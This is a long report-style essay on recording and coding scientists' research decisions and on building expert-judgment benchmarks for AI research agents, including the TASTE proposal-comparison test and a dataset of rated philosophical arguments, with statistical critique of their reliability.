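| Rationale | He suspected a bug |
| Confidence | Not recorded |
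| **Second layer: added afterwards** | |
| Outcome, 5 December | No bug. The benchmark swaps in activity from another input for the parts left out of the circuit. One of those parts gives the same output for every valid input, so the swap changed nothing |
| Possible lesson | Check early whether the benchmark can detect a missing part |

The decision looks sensible in the first layer. Another researcher, leogao, advises treating any surprising result in one's own experiment as 80% likely to be a bug (*leogao's Shortform*). Even if that estimate is right, someone who follows the advice will search for a nonexistent bug one time in five.

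The record also has gaps that are easy to miss when reading the story. Kwa did not write down how confident he was that there was a bug, or when he would stop looking for one. A line such as "80% a bug; if I find nothing by Thursday, I'll check whether two connections could be enough" would have recorded both. He also wrote no entries between 28 November and 5 December, so even the first layer of this record comes from his memory of that week.

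The choice of which decisions to annotate can leak the outcome, because an annotator who knows that a project failed will look for the mistake that caused the failure. It is safer to schedule entries in advance, for instance every Friday and before any experiment that will take more than a week.

### Whether reviewing decisions improves them

Researchers are more likely to keep such records if doing so helps them too. The closest evidence comes from debriefs, in which people discuss a recent event and what to do differently next time. The US Army calls them after-action reviews and has used them for decades. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 without three unusually large results.

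The reported improvements of 25% and 21% are changes in percentile rank. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person or team that held debriefs would do better than about 75% of those that did not, or 71% when the large results are excluded. This is a big effect for a discussion that lasted about 18 minutes on average. Debriefs led by a facilitator seemed to work better, though only two samples had no facilitator.

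These findings may not carry over well to research. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations, more than half were medical, and many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random. It is usually clear what went wrong in a simulated emergency, but often not in a failed research project. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also excluded private diaries, because their definition of a debrief requires a second source of information, such as a colleague or a video. Their results therefore support reviewing a journal with someone else more than keeping one alone.

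Their definition also requires that the purpose be learning, not evaluation, because people share less when they expect to be punished for what they say. If a laboratory head used research journals to decide promotions, researchers would probably soon become very cautious about what they wrote in them.

### Missing failures and single outcomes

Published post-mortems are a biased sample of failed projects. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study that Smith and colleagues cite in support of their decision, notes that few negative results about SAEs had appeared. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the study's team describes being repeatedly misled by promising results whose gains vanished once they found a stronger baseline. This discouraged them because they had wanted SAEs to win. A less persistent team could have published the early gains, and a team worried about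 its next grant might have published nothing.

Published post-mortems are probably least likely to cover failures that make someone look careless or that have no clear lesson, such as a project that ended because the student left. An agent that learns only from published post-mortems may conclude that projects end after a decisive experiment. A developer can reduce this bias by asking a laboratory about every project it started in a given year, instead of asking for volunteers.

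Even a complete set of projects gives only one outcome for each. Suppose that 40% of a good chooser's projects succeed, compared with 25% of an average chooser's. If we compare one project from each, the two outcomes will match 55% of the time, and only the average chooser's project will succeed 15% of the time. To tell the two apart reliably with a standard statistical test, we would need about 150 projects from each, more than most scientists lead in a career.

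A developer should therefore not label the decision to start a project good or bad based on whether the project succeeded. Forecasts about single experiments are more useful for judging a researcher, because she can make dozens a year. For larger decisions, the developer can show the first layer of the record to other experts who don't know how the project ended and ask what they would have done.

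## From recordings to usable records

Before other experts can judge a decision from what the scientist knew at the time, someone has to find that decision in the recording, and there is a lot to search through. In *Think-Aloud Computing* (Krosnick, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), 12 people thought aloud while they wrote code, made slides or built 3D models. The median participant produced 172 utterances (stretches of speech between pauses) in about half an hour, and one participant who looked at the results said there was "a lot of garbage in there".

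The table shows one passage of an hour-long recording at each stage of the process. The passage comes from the invented session in which a researcher noticed a sudden drop in her training loss, found that the validation loss was flat, and stopped the run.

| Step | What happens to the passage | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Software turns her speech into text and adds times | Her tone, and the nine seconds when she said nothing |
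| Alignment | An editor links each sentence to the plot on her screen | Anything she looked at without mentioning it |
| Cutting | The editor groups everything from "There's a step" to "Kill it" as one decision | The link to her earlier decision about how long to train |
| Labelling | The editor sorts her options, evidence and choice into a decision record | Remarks that fit no field |
| Filling gaps | Someone asks why two more epochs weren't worth the cost, or a model guesses | The difference between what she thought and what sounds right |
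| Checking | She corrects the record | Mistakes and blunt remarks that she would rather not keep |
| Removal | The editor takes out names, unpublished results and other people's words | Details that another expert would need to judge the decision |

### Transcription and alignment

Transcription used to be the most tedious step, but Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, takes only 10 to 15 minutes per session, according to *Knowledge Elicitation Efficiency Metrics*, a page of notes on automated elicitation. Whisper sometimes transcribes silence as stock phrases such as "Thank you", which Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had to filter out of their transcripts in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. The editor of a research recording should therefore keep the audio and mark the pauses.

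A transcript alone is often useless because a researcher says "it's flat" without naming the curve. Krosnick and colleagues built a program that stores each utterance with a video of the screen and the software commands the person used. A version for research would also need to log which plot was open, the run's settings and the code version. Matching speech to the screen works least well when the researcher makes very quick judgments. If she glances at a plot and closes it without speaking, the video shows the plot, but the editor has no comment to attach to it.

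### Where one decision ends

Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CLEARFAIRY*, automated most of the remaining steps for web designers. Their program, ClearFairy, works inside the design tool Figma and records what the designer says and every change she makes, taking a screenshot after each one. A language model groups neighbouring sentences about the same element or purpose, and the program groups repeated identical actions. A model then links the sentences to the actions and attaches leftover remarks, such as "looks fine", to the decision before or after.

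Son and colleagues tested this on 52 recordings by six designers. Two of the researchers independently divided 12 of the recordings, and even they did not fully agree on where to cut (their chance-corrected agreement was 0.67). ClearFairy found about three-quarters of the boundaries people had marked, and about three-quarters of the boundaries it placed were right. A model that saw only the transcript found 93% of the boundaries, but only 53% of those it placed were right because it split single decisions into pieces. The screenshots and action logs are therefore worth collecting even if nobody will watch the video.

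The designers made about two of these decisions a minute, many as small as the spacing between two buttons. Research decisions vary much more in length. The researcher decided to stop her run in under a minute, but that choice also depended on a training plan she may have made weeks earlier, outside the recording. Son and colleagues suggest that their approach would suit literature reviews, but they did not test it with scientists.

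### Coding transcripts by machine

Labelling, which psychologists call coding, puts every transcript into the same form so that researchers can compare them. Wurgaft and colleagues automated this step in what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment ever run. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, one answer is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4.

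They represented each attempt as a search graph. Its nodes are the sets of numbers available to the player, and its edges are the operations that lead from one set to another. If a player says "eight over eight is one", the graph gets an edge from {4, 7, 8, 8} to {1, 4, 7}. If she says "I need a six and a four", the graph gets a subgoal, which is an edge pointing backwards from 24. A language model read each transcript and wrote a short program that built the graph. Another program checked the arithmetic and sent faulty graphs back for correction, up to five times.

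To measure agreement, two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand. They compared graphs by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other and dividing by the size of the graphs:

$$d = \frac{\text{edits}}{\max(|V_1|,|V_2|) + \max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}$$

Here |V| is the number of nodes in a graph, |E| is the number of edges, and identical graphs score 0. Wurgaft and colleagues tested seven language models, and all of them agreed with the human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, though the best three came fairly close. They call the agreement moderate. The human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes for 50 attempts, so the full set of 4,947 would have taken about 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, coded them all in under two hours for $74, and much stronger models are now available.

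With that many graphs, the researchers could see what people commonly failed to consider, which no single recording could have shown. Some problems could only be solved using division, and 47% of the players who got these wrong never tried it. Another result depended on which model coded the recordings. In Claude's graphs, players who set one subgoal succeeded more often than players who set none (65% to 53%), but this pattern was weaker or not significant when either of the next two best models did the coding. Anyone who draws conclusions from machine-coded recordings should repeat the analysis with a second model.

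Coding research recordings will be much harder, because nobody can list the possible next steps in a research project, and no program can check whether a model has correctly recorded a scientist's doubt about a dataset. In the Game of 24, by contrast, there are at most 3,888 ways to combine four numbers in three steps, and a program can check every one.

The graphs also had no place for remarks such as "There has to be some multiplication here." The speaker has not calculated anything, but she has a sense of where the answer lies. In research, such remarks are close to what a developer most wants to collect, so a coding scheme needs a field for hunches from the start.

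### Asking for the missing reasons

A well-cut and correctly labelled record may still lack a rationale. Son and colleagues graded explanations as strong, weak or empty. A strong explanation refers to relevant features of the situation, prior knowledge, or a reasoned comparison of alternatives. A weak one gives a superficial reason or a bare preference, and an empty one gives almost no reason. Two researchers independently graded 60 decisions, with an agreement of 0.71. The language model that grades explanations in ClearFairy matched human grades about 80% of the time.

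When a designer's explanation is weak or empty, ClearFairy attaches a question to the relevant part of the design, such as why the logo is on the left and the sign-in button on the right. She can finish what she is doing before answering. After she answers a few questions, the program also suggests reasons for her new decisions, based on the reasons she has already given. She can accept, reject or add to each suggestion.

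Twelve professional designers spent half an hour on one web design task with ClearFairy and half an hour on another with plain think-aloud. In the plain sessions, 14% of decisions had strong explanations, compared with 83% in the ClearFairy sessions. The designers' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods, though 12 people are too few to rule out a difference. The ClearFairy sessions produced 417 decision steps, which Son and colleagues have released as a dataset.

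The increase is too large to be noise, but some of it comes from how it was measured. The program asked questions meant to turn weak explanations into strong ones, and its own grader then scored the answers by the same criteria. Those criteria also rate a bare preference as weak, even when it is the honest reason. The laboratory head told his students something useful when he admitted that his choice of method was partly a "personal bias". Asking a scientist to improve on such an answer encourages her to find a more respectable reason, though some of the designers still answered that they simply liked familiar elements.

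Son and colleagues also explored whether the records could help a model anticipate a designer's next step. They showed each designer two consecutive steps and three possible next steps written by a language model: one written without any records, one using the designer's records without the clarified reasons, and one using the records with the reasons. In 60 choices, designers said they would most likely take the step written using records with reasons 40 times, the one written without records 12 times, and the one written using records without reasons 8 times.

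This suggests that the reasons helped and a list of past actions did not. But the designers were choosing among machine-written options, so the result does not show that the model predicted what they did. They may also have preferred a step because it echoed their own explanations.

### Whether an accepted reason is the real one

The designers accepted 61% of ClearFairy's guesses unchanged, made additions to another 24% and rejected 15%. Son and colleagues count the first two groups together and report that 85% were accepted. They also say that the designers reviewed each guess carefully because their answers affected later guesses, and the rejections support this.

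But accepting a reason shows only that the designer is willing to give it. Nisbett and Wilson's worry about plausible but wrong reasons is stronger here, because suggesting a reason amounts to asking a leading question. The program also bases its guesses on the designer's earlier reasons, so a record full of accepted guesses will make her look more consistent than she is.

Plausible reasons are easy to produce. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) put people who knew nothing about a field through the procedures used on experts, and they built plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. A language model can draw on much more than common sense. *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models* (Van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach, 2025) compared human and AI interviewers on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and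 had both humans and AI turn the interviews into ontologies, which are structured lists of the things in a field and how they relate. The notes in *Knowledge Elicitation Efficiency Metrics*, which appear to summarise this study, report that 19 to 32% of the classes in the AI-built ontologies could not be traced to the interviews. Many of these classes were correct, but they came from the model's training data.

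A correct guess saves time for a designer documenting her work, but it is much less useful to the developer of an AI research agent, because if one model can guess a reason, the agent probably could too. Rejected and amended guesses are more useful because they show where the expert's thinking differs from the model's guess. A record should therefore keep the guess, the expert's verdict and anything she added in her own words. If each guess in the design dataset concerned one decision, the designer approved the guessed reason without adding anything for roughly a third of the 417 steps. Those reasons should not count as independent evidence of how designers think.

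A developer could test whether experts' acceptance of a model's guessed reasons is informative by mixing in plausible reasons that are known to be false. If experts accept most of those too, their approval is weak evidence that a reason is correct. Another check is to have the expert state her own reason for a random tenth of the decisions before she sees the model's guess, and compare the two. Sometimes the recording shows whether a guess is right. If the model's guess is that a researcher stopped her run because the validation loss was flat, but she opened that plot only after stopping, the guess is wrong even if she agrees with it.

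### Consent and confidentiality

The researcher's consent doesn't cover other people's data or messages that appear in the recording. If her run used data from a hospital, the hospital has to allow this use of it. If a colleague's message appeared on her screen, the editor should cut it unless the colleague agrees to its use. Some places, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, so recording a laboratory meeting may need the consent of everyone present.

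The researcher should also be able to agree to some uses and refuse others. If she changes her mind, the developer can easily delete a test question or a line in a prompt, but removing the effect of one example from a model already trained on it is very hard. It therefore makes sense to ask separately for permission to train on the record, after she has seen the finished version.

The research prototypes sent data to outside companies. Krosnick and colleagues sent audio to a Microsoft service and streamed the screen video to YouTube, while ClearFairy used a Google service for speech and an OpenAI model for everything else. That was reasonable for games of tic-tac-toe and practice websites, but not for a laboratory with unpublished results, patient data or unreleased models. A laboratory can avoid sending out most of its data by running the software on its own computers. Whisper is free to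 download, and so are two of the three models that agreed best with human coders in the Game of 24 study, though those two made more errors than Claude. Recording one window instead of the whole screen also reduces the risk of capturing passwords and private messages.

Removing confidential details can make a record useless. If an editor changes the name of a dataset to "dataset A", no other expert can tell whether a score of 61% is low. The editor can often fix this by adding the relevant fact, such as "other groups get about 70% on this data". If that would reveal too much, the laboratory could keep the full version for its own use and release it once the paper is published. This doesn't work for abandoned projects, which may never lead to a paper. Removing the scientist's name offers little protection in a small field, where colleagues may recognise her from the problem she is working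 on.

### Speaking for the recorder

Experts may say different things when they know someone will keep the recording. Krosnick and colleagues expect think-aloud to work badly for people who are uncomfortable with it, and suspect that beginners will stay quiet for fear of being wrong. Their program lets people delete utterances afterwards, which probably makes them speak more freely but also lets them remove their mistakes. Son and colleagues asked their designers to imagine they were streaming to a live audience, so the recordings contain explanations for other people as well as private thoughts.

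Many people also say less than they are asked to. Wurgaft and colleagues used a voice detector that reminded quiet participants to talk, and still had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant. The participants were paid volunteers online, and scientists who agreed to a session in person would probably do better. Participants who thought aloud also took longer, averaging 125 seconds per problem compared with 118 for a silent group on the same problems.

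None of these studies compared recorded experts with unrecorded ones, and it is hard to see how anyone could. More practically, researchers could promise some scientists that nobody outside the laboratory will hear the recording, tell others that it will be released, and count how often each group admits to a guess, a preference or a mistake.

### What an hour yields

The psychologist Robert Hoffman measured the yield of elicitation methods in informative propositions per minute, counting each separate statement that added to what the interviewer had already collected. He worked with experts who interpret terrain from aerial photographs, and his methods included structured interviews, photographs without the usual background information, and "tough cases". His measure can compare very different methods, but it counts a trivial fact and a decisive cue equally.

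Burton and colleagues compared four methods in two fields where the expert's task was classification, with eight experts in each. They tested structured interviews; protocol analysis, where researchers analyse transcripts of experts thinking aloud; card sorts, where experts put cards into piles and explain the difference; and laddered grids, where experts build a hierarchy of categories by answering questions about each level. Protocol analysis was the least efficient of the four, though it was commonly used.

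This is a reason not to rely on think-aloud, but it may not apply fully to research. Sorting and laddering produce categories directly, which helps when the task is to classify things, but they are less suited to showing how a scientist changes her mind as results come in. If hand transcription and coding caused much of the inefficiency, software has also removed a good part of it. Extracting rules from transcripts still takes judgment, so it is worth having two people do it independently. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, a study of experts on lighting for industrial inspection, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues had two engineers do this with the same interviews.

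Prompting can also make think-aloud more productive. By ClearFairy's own grading, the designers explained about 7 decisions well in half an hour of plain think-aloud and about 29 with the program's questions. But most of those decisions were tiny, and an hour of research might contain only one or two that another scientist would want to know about.

A card sort may be the easiest way to start collecting judgments about results. A developer could give a scientist 30 plots, ask her to sort them into those she believes, those she would check and those she would ignore, and then ask her how the piles differ. The plots she hesitates over would suit a longer think-aloud session.

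## Expert judgments as tests for AI systems

After a scientist sorts 30 plots into piles by how much she believes them, a developer can use her piles to test an AI research agent by showing it the same plots and counting how often it chooses the same pile. The count is only useful if the developer has some reason to think that her piles are right, or at least that other good scientists would sort the plots the same way.

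### From a judgment to a test question

A test question needs a situation, a set of possible answers and a label for the best one. The researcher who gave up on her error detector can supply a good situation. By June she had tried three remedies, and her detector's score on medical questions had risen from 58% to 61%. A developer could give an agent her figures up to that point and ask whether it would try a fourth remedy, test a simple baseline or stop. The question must leave out the classifier her colleague trained in July, because mentioning it would give away the answer.

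Her own choice would make a bad label, since she carried on and later said she should have tested the baseline in January. The developer can instead ask five researchers who don't know how the project ended. If at least four would test the baseline, that answer can be the label. If they split three to two, the developer should drop the question or find out what they disagree about.

Many research decisions don't come with a short list of answers. An easier format for these is the preference pair, two items with a label for the one an expert judged better. Any two proposals or critiques can form a pair, and nobody has to grade free text. However, an agent can get half of the pairs right by guessing, so a test needs many pairs to show whether an agent's score reflects good judgment or luck.

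### How disagreement limits a score

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent experts give the same judgment on the same item. To see how it limits a score, suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each expert finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement A is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

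If experts agree on 68% of pairs, each of them is right about 80% of the time. A perfect judge, marked against one expert's labels, would score only about 80%, because it would lose a mark wherever the expert was wrong. If experts agree on 53% of pairs, a perfect judge would score about 62%, and a developer who saw that score would probably think the judge was mediocre.

A model can therefore agree with an expert more often than the experts agree with each other, simply by being more accurate than they are. But if a model that was always right would score 80%, a model that scores 90% must be reproducing some of the expert's mistakes.

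Real experts who trained together may make the same mistakes and so agree more often than their accuracy warrants. Some pairs also have no right answer, because researchers want different things from a project. On those pairs, a high score shows only that the model can predict what this group prefers.

Expert comparisons mean little when the experts don't agree with each other, as Baig and colleagues found in a side study. Researchers compared paraphrased human research proposals with proposals by an AI system, and each side won about half the time. But the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time, so they could have missed a large difference in quality. The AI system also tied with a plain language model that had none of its added components. Baig and colleagues attributed both results mostly to noise.

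### Building TASTE

The main study by Baig and colleagues produced TASTE, a test of whether AI models can pick the better of two AI safety proposals. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and inferred what question might have motivated it. One was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45.

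Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question. AI graders and an AI agent working with human feedback cut these to three per question, 135 in all, each roughly 280 words long. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human ones. Baig and colleagues thought this improved quality, but it also means that the test contains few ideas unlike those people had already proposed.

The judges were 10 researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, enough to know the field but not enough for most people to call them senior scientists. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, using a rubric that listed the criteria and described what each score meant. An overall score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 meant the sort of idea a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and 5 meant the work of a full-time, experienced researcher. The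 judges also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

The four researchers first worked alone for 90 minutes on a group of five questions. They then split into two pairs, and each pair spent 60 minutes discussing its disagreements before revising its scores. Baig and colleagues recorded these conversations. The pairs did not discuss the proposals with each other, so each pair's judgments could serve as a check on the other's. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair.

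| Confidence of the researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The rise in agreement from 53% to 68% thus came from both discussion and discarding every judgment that was not strongly confident. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which fell slightly across all judgments. It may have helped the confident judgments, where agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only about 60 to 70 comparisons at each stage, chance could explain that difference.

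Some further evidence supports discussion. When Baig and colleagues averaged the confident researchers' original scores with their partners' instead of using the revised ones, agreement was 57%, so discussion may do something that averaging does not. All seven researchers who still had strongly confident preferences after discussion agreed with the other pair more on those preferences than on their first impressions, but four of the seven had four or fewer such preferences. Asking for confidence takes almost no effort and is clearly worth doing. Discussion takes an hour, so someone should test it on a larger sample before treating it as necessary.

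### Where the 77% comes from

Counting only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 comparisons. To get more, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions, since a researcher who gave one proposal a 4 and another a 2 had in effect preferred the first.

They kept a pair if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

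Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues had to simulate a second opinion. For each proposal, they randomly picked one score from the two researchers who had scored it but had not discussed it with the labelling researcher. The pair counted as agreement if these scores put the proposals in the same order as the labeller's. For example, if the labeller gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2, then scores of 3 for A and 2 for B would count as agreement. Baig and colleagues left out ties, which removed seven pairs, and found 77% agreement on the other 85.

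That estimate could be too low, because a strict researcher may have scored A and a lenient one B. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. But the estimate could also be too high. When they varied which pairs they removed to enforce the limit of ten, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. They also checked their filters on the same judgments that went into the test, so agreement might be lower on new judgments. Even with the limit, four proposals appear ten times each. Removing those four leaves 52 pairs, with about 70% agreement.

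By the formula above, 77% agreement would mean that a perfect judge scores about 87%. The true maximum may be higher because the labels come from confident researchers with clear preferences, while the second opinions could come from anyone.

The labels also come from very few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, which together make up 71% of the test. On proposals for the same question, the first researcher's confident preferences after discussion matched the other pair's 62% of the time, only slightly more often than that researcher's first impressions did (59%). A model could raise its TASTE score a lot by learning these two people's preferences.

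### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues had a language model summarise the recorded discussions and sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column below gives a possible way to settle each kind of disagreement.

| Main cause | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | An experiment, or judges from the right specialty |
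| Different weight given to importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Probably nothing |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | A second reading |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Better writing |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | A clearer rubric |
| Other | 19% | |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or not knowing the literature. These reveal little about anyone's judgment, and a careful organiser could prevent many of them. Disagreements that came from different expectations are more informative, because recording them shows which fact each person's verdict depends on. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrower areas, which should reduce this kind of disagreement.

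Disagreements that come from different priorities are the hardest to deal with. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a simple project to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, because it was a natural first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other but still disagreed, and hardly changed their rankings. If a developer labels either proposal as better, a model will lose marks for applying the other researcher's priorities.

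### What the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. They gave each model the rubric and two proposals and had it predict which one a particular researcher had preferred. They averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, to cancel out any bias toward the first one, and over versions with and without the motivating questions.

Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59%, and xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 58%. Some of the most capable models did worse, including Anthropic's Opus 5 at 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. Anthropic's small, older Haiku 4.5 beat both with 56%, though its score fell to 40% without the four proposals that appear ten times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

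With 92 pairs, these scores are very imprecise. The standard error of a score s on n independent pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.05$$

so the 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50% to 70%. It is probably wider in practice, because the pairs share proposals. There is also the problem of picking the winner. If 19 people answered all 92 questions by tossing coins, the best of them would be expected to score about 60%.

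Fable 5 may still have some real ability. It improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. However, both tests used the same 92 pairs, so a lucky set could have helped in both. Bad labels probably don't fully explain its low score, because it got only 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the second opinions supported the label.

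The gap between the best model and the researchers is also uncertain. If the pairs are treated as independent, the difference of 17 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points. Without the four repeated proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a gap that chance could easily produce.

One reason for the low scores is that models gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered its question. The researchers and the models had the same rubric, which included an instruction not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% with the question shown and 47% with it hidden. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, or about three pairs per model.

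The models also seem to have weighed importance and novelty differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty matched the researchers' labels better (0.36 to 0.51) but had little relation to the models' preferences. So the models could recognise novelty to some extent but gave it less weight than the researchers did. It isn't obvious that the researchers were right to give it more, and someone who cares mainly about importance might prefer the models' choices.

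Newer models did not reliably do better. Haiku 4.5, the oldest model tested, outscored 13 of the 18 released after it. A score below 50%, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, can be due to chance, but it can also result from consistently preferring the proposals the researchers disliked, as Fable 5 did when it saw the question that both proposals answered.

### Adding the rubric and example judgments

Baig and colleagues also tested whether models do better with the rubric, with examples of the researchers' judgments, or with both. The examples came from 30 questions. For each question, the prompt included all three proposals and every judgment made with medium or strong confidence, with scores, rankings and comments from before and after the discussion. The test pairs came from other questions.

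| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The rubric helped all five models, though some only slightly. Adding examples to the rubric raised the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 by six or seven points and lowered Opus 5's by ten. Most of these changes amount to fewer than ten pairs, too few to conclude that examples suit one company's models and not another's.

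The models' written explanations are more informative than the scores. In one, the model described the researcher it was predicting as a conservative scorer who usually gave a 3 and marked down anything that relied heavily on synthetic data, then chose the proposal that better fit that description. Baig and colleagues regard this as overfitting, meaning the model has learned accidental features of the examples instead of a skill it could use elsewhere. Predicting a particular scorer's habits may be a good strategy on a test where two people supplied most of the labels, but it is of little use to a developer who wants an agent with good judgment.

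Scores also depended on the wording of the request. When Baig and colleagues asked models for their own opinion instead of a prediction of a researcher's, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and would have beaten Fable 5, which stayed at 60%. Grok 4.5 fell from 58% to 50%. Laboratories should not choose a model based on a ranking that changes this much with one instruction.

### Ninety hours for 92 pairs

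The 45 questions made nine groups of five. Four researchers each spent two and a half hours on every group, so the judgments took 9 × 4 × 2.5 = 90 researcher-hours, or about an hour for each pair in the final test. This total excludes time spent writing the proposals, designing the rubric and analysing the results.

Halving the test's margin of error takes four times as many pairs, so getting from ±10 percentage points to ±5 would take about 370 pairs and 360 hours. Getting to ±3 would take about 1,000 of each. These figures assume that new pairs take no longer to produce than the first ones and use enough different proposals to count as independent.

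Even so, the researchers had only two and a half hours for 15 proposals, or ten minutes each, including the discussion. Few people would commit two fellows to a four-month project after ten minutes' thought. The recorded misreadings and gaps in knowledge of the literature also suggest that some of the researchers were rushed. If so, TASTE measures agreement with first impressions more than with considered judgment.

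Baig and colleagues partly accept this. In December 2025, they entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the Anthropic fellowship without telling the selectors. Of 74 proposals, one of theirs came 37th and the other came last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Baig and colleagues think researchers who have up to 30 minutes can find selected AI proposals comparable to human ones, which they attribute partly to the short time and partly to real quality. They also think the people in their side study would have needed more time and a discussion to give good answers.

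Ten minutes may be enough to judge the cases in TASTE, because its filters keep only those where a researcher was confident and saw a large difference. But this makes it a test of clear cases, so it provides little evidence about the much closer calls a laboratory faces when choosing among its ten best ideas.

The comparison with models is also uneven because the researchers gave their labels after talking to a colleague, while each model judged alone. Models might score higher if several of them discussed the proposals. More reasoning time is a simpler substitute, but only Fable 5 improved with it at both comparing pairs and scoring single proposals.

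A developer with another 90 hours to spend would probably do better to have specialists judge fewer proposals for half an hour each, with access to the literature. That would produce fewer pairs, but it would show whether longer thought changes experts' minds. If it often does, collecting more ten-minute judgments would waste money.

### Rating arguments instead of projects

Experts may agree more if the question is narrower. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, using questions that nobody knows how to settle, such as whether utilitarianism is the best theory of ethics. People on both sides of such a debate can often agree that a particular objection is good. The dataset covers topics including AI safety, decision theory, philosophy of mind and politics, and its judgments are about arguments, not experiments or data.

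Each item pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. Raters score how central the criticised point is to the position, how strong the criticism is, and whether its claims are correct. They also score how clear the critique is, how much of it is irrelevant, and whether it sticks to a single issue, then give an overall rating from 0 to 1.

One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. Another critique correctly locates the moral claim in the second premise, since "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs" includes her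 beliefs about what people ought to do. The raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Anthropic's Opus 4 wrongly gave the first critique a perfect score for correctness.

Raters' separate scores can also differ when they agree in substance. Four raters scored a critique of approval voting from 0.55 to 0.94 for strength and from 0.33 to 0.50 for centrality. The rater who gave the highest strength score gave nearly the lowest centrality score. The four overall ratings were much closer, from 0.27 to 0.35. Raters apparently divide the same opinion between the two scores in different ways, so Cooper and colleagues advise using only the product of strength and centrality.

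Rating a short item takes about 5 to 15 minutes. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the first version, which would take nearly 160 hours at ten minutes each. Five other people supplied 512 more ratings. When raters differed widely, they discussed the item and could add a revised rating, but the original stayed in the dataset. Keeping the original is good practice because it lets others measure how much discussion changes opinions.

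Cooper also reviewed the ratings on which she disagreed most with the best AI raters. This takes little effort and can find slips, but it misses any that the AI models also make. If she revises her ratings toward the models' more often than she should, the models' scores will rise without their judgment improving.

The dataset has since grown to 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It covers more topics than before, but still averages only about 1.5 ratings per argument. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average expert rating, multiplied by 100. The dataset's creators estimate that the best achievable score is around 85, based on about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently.

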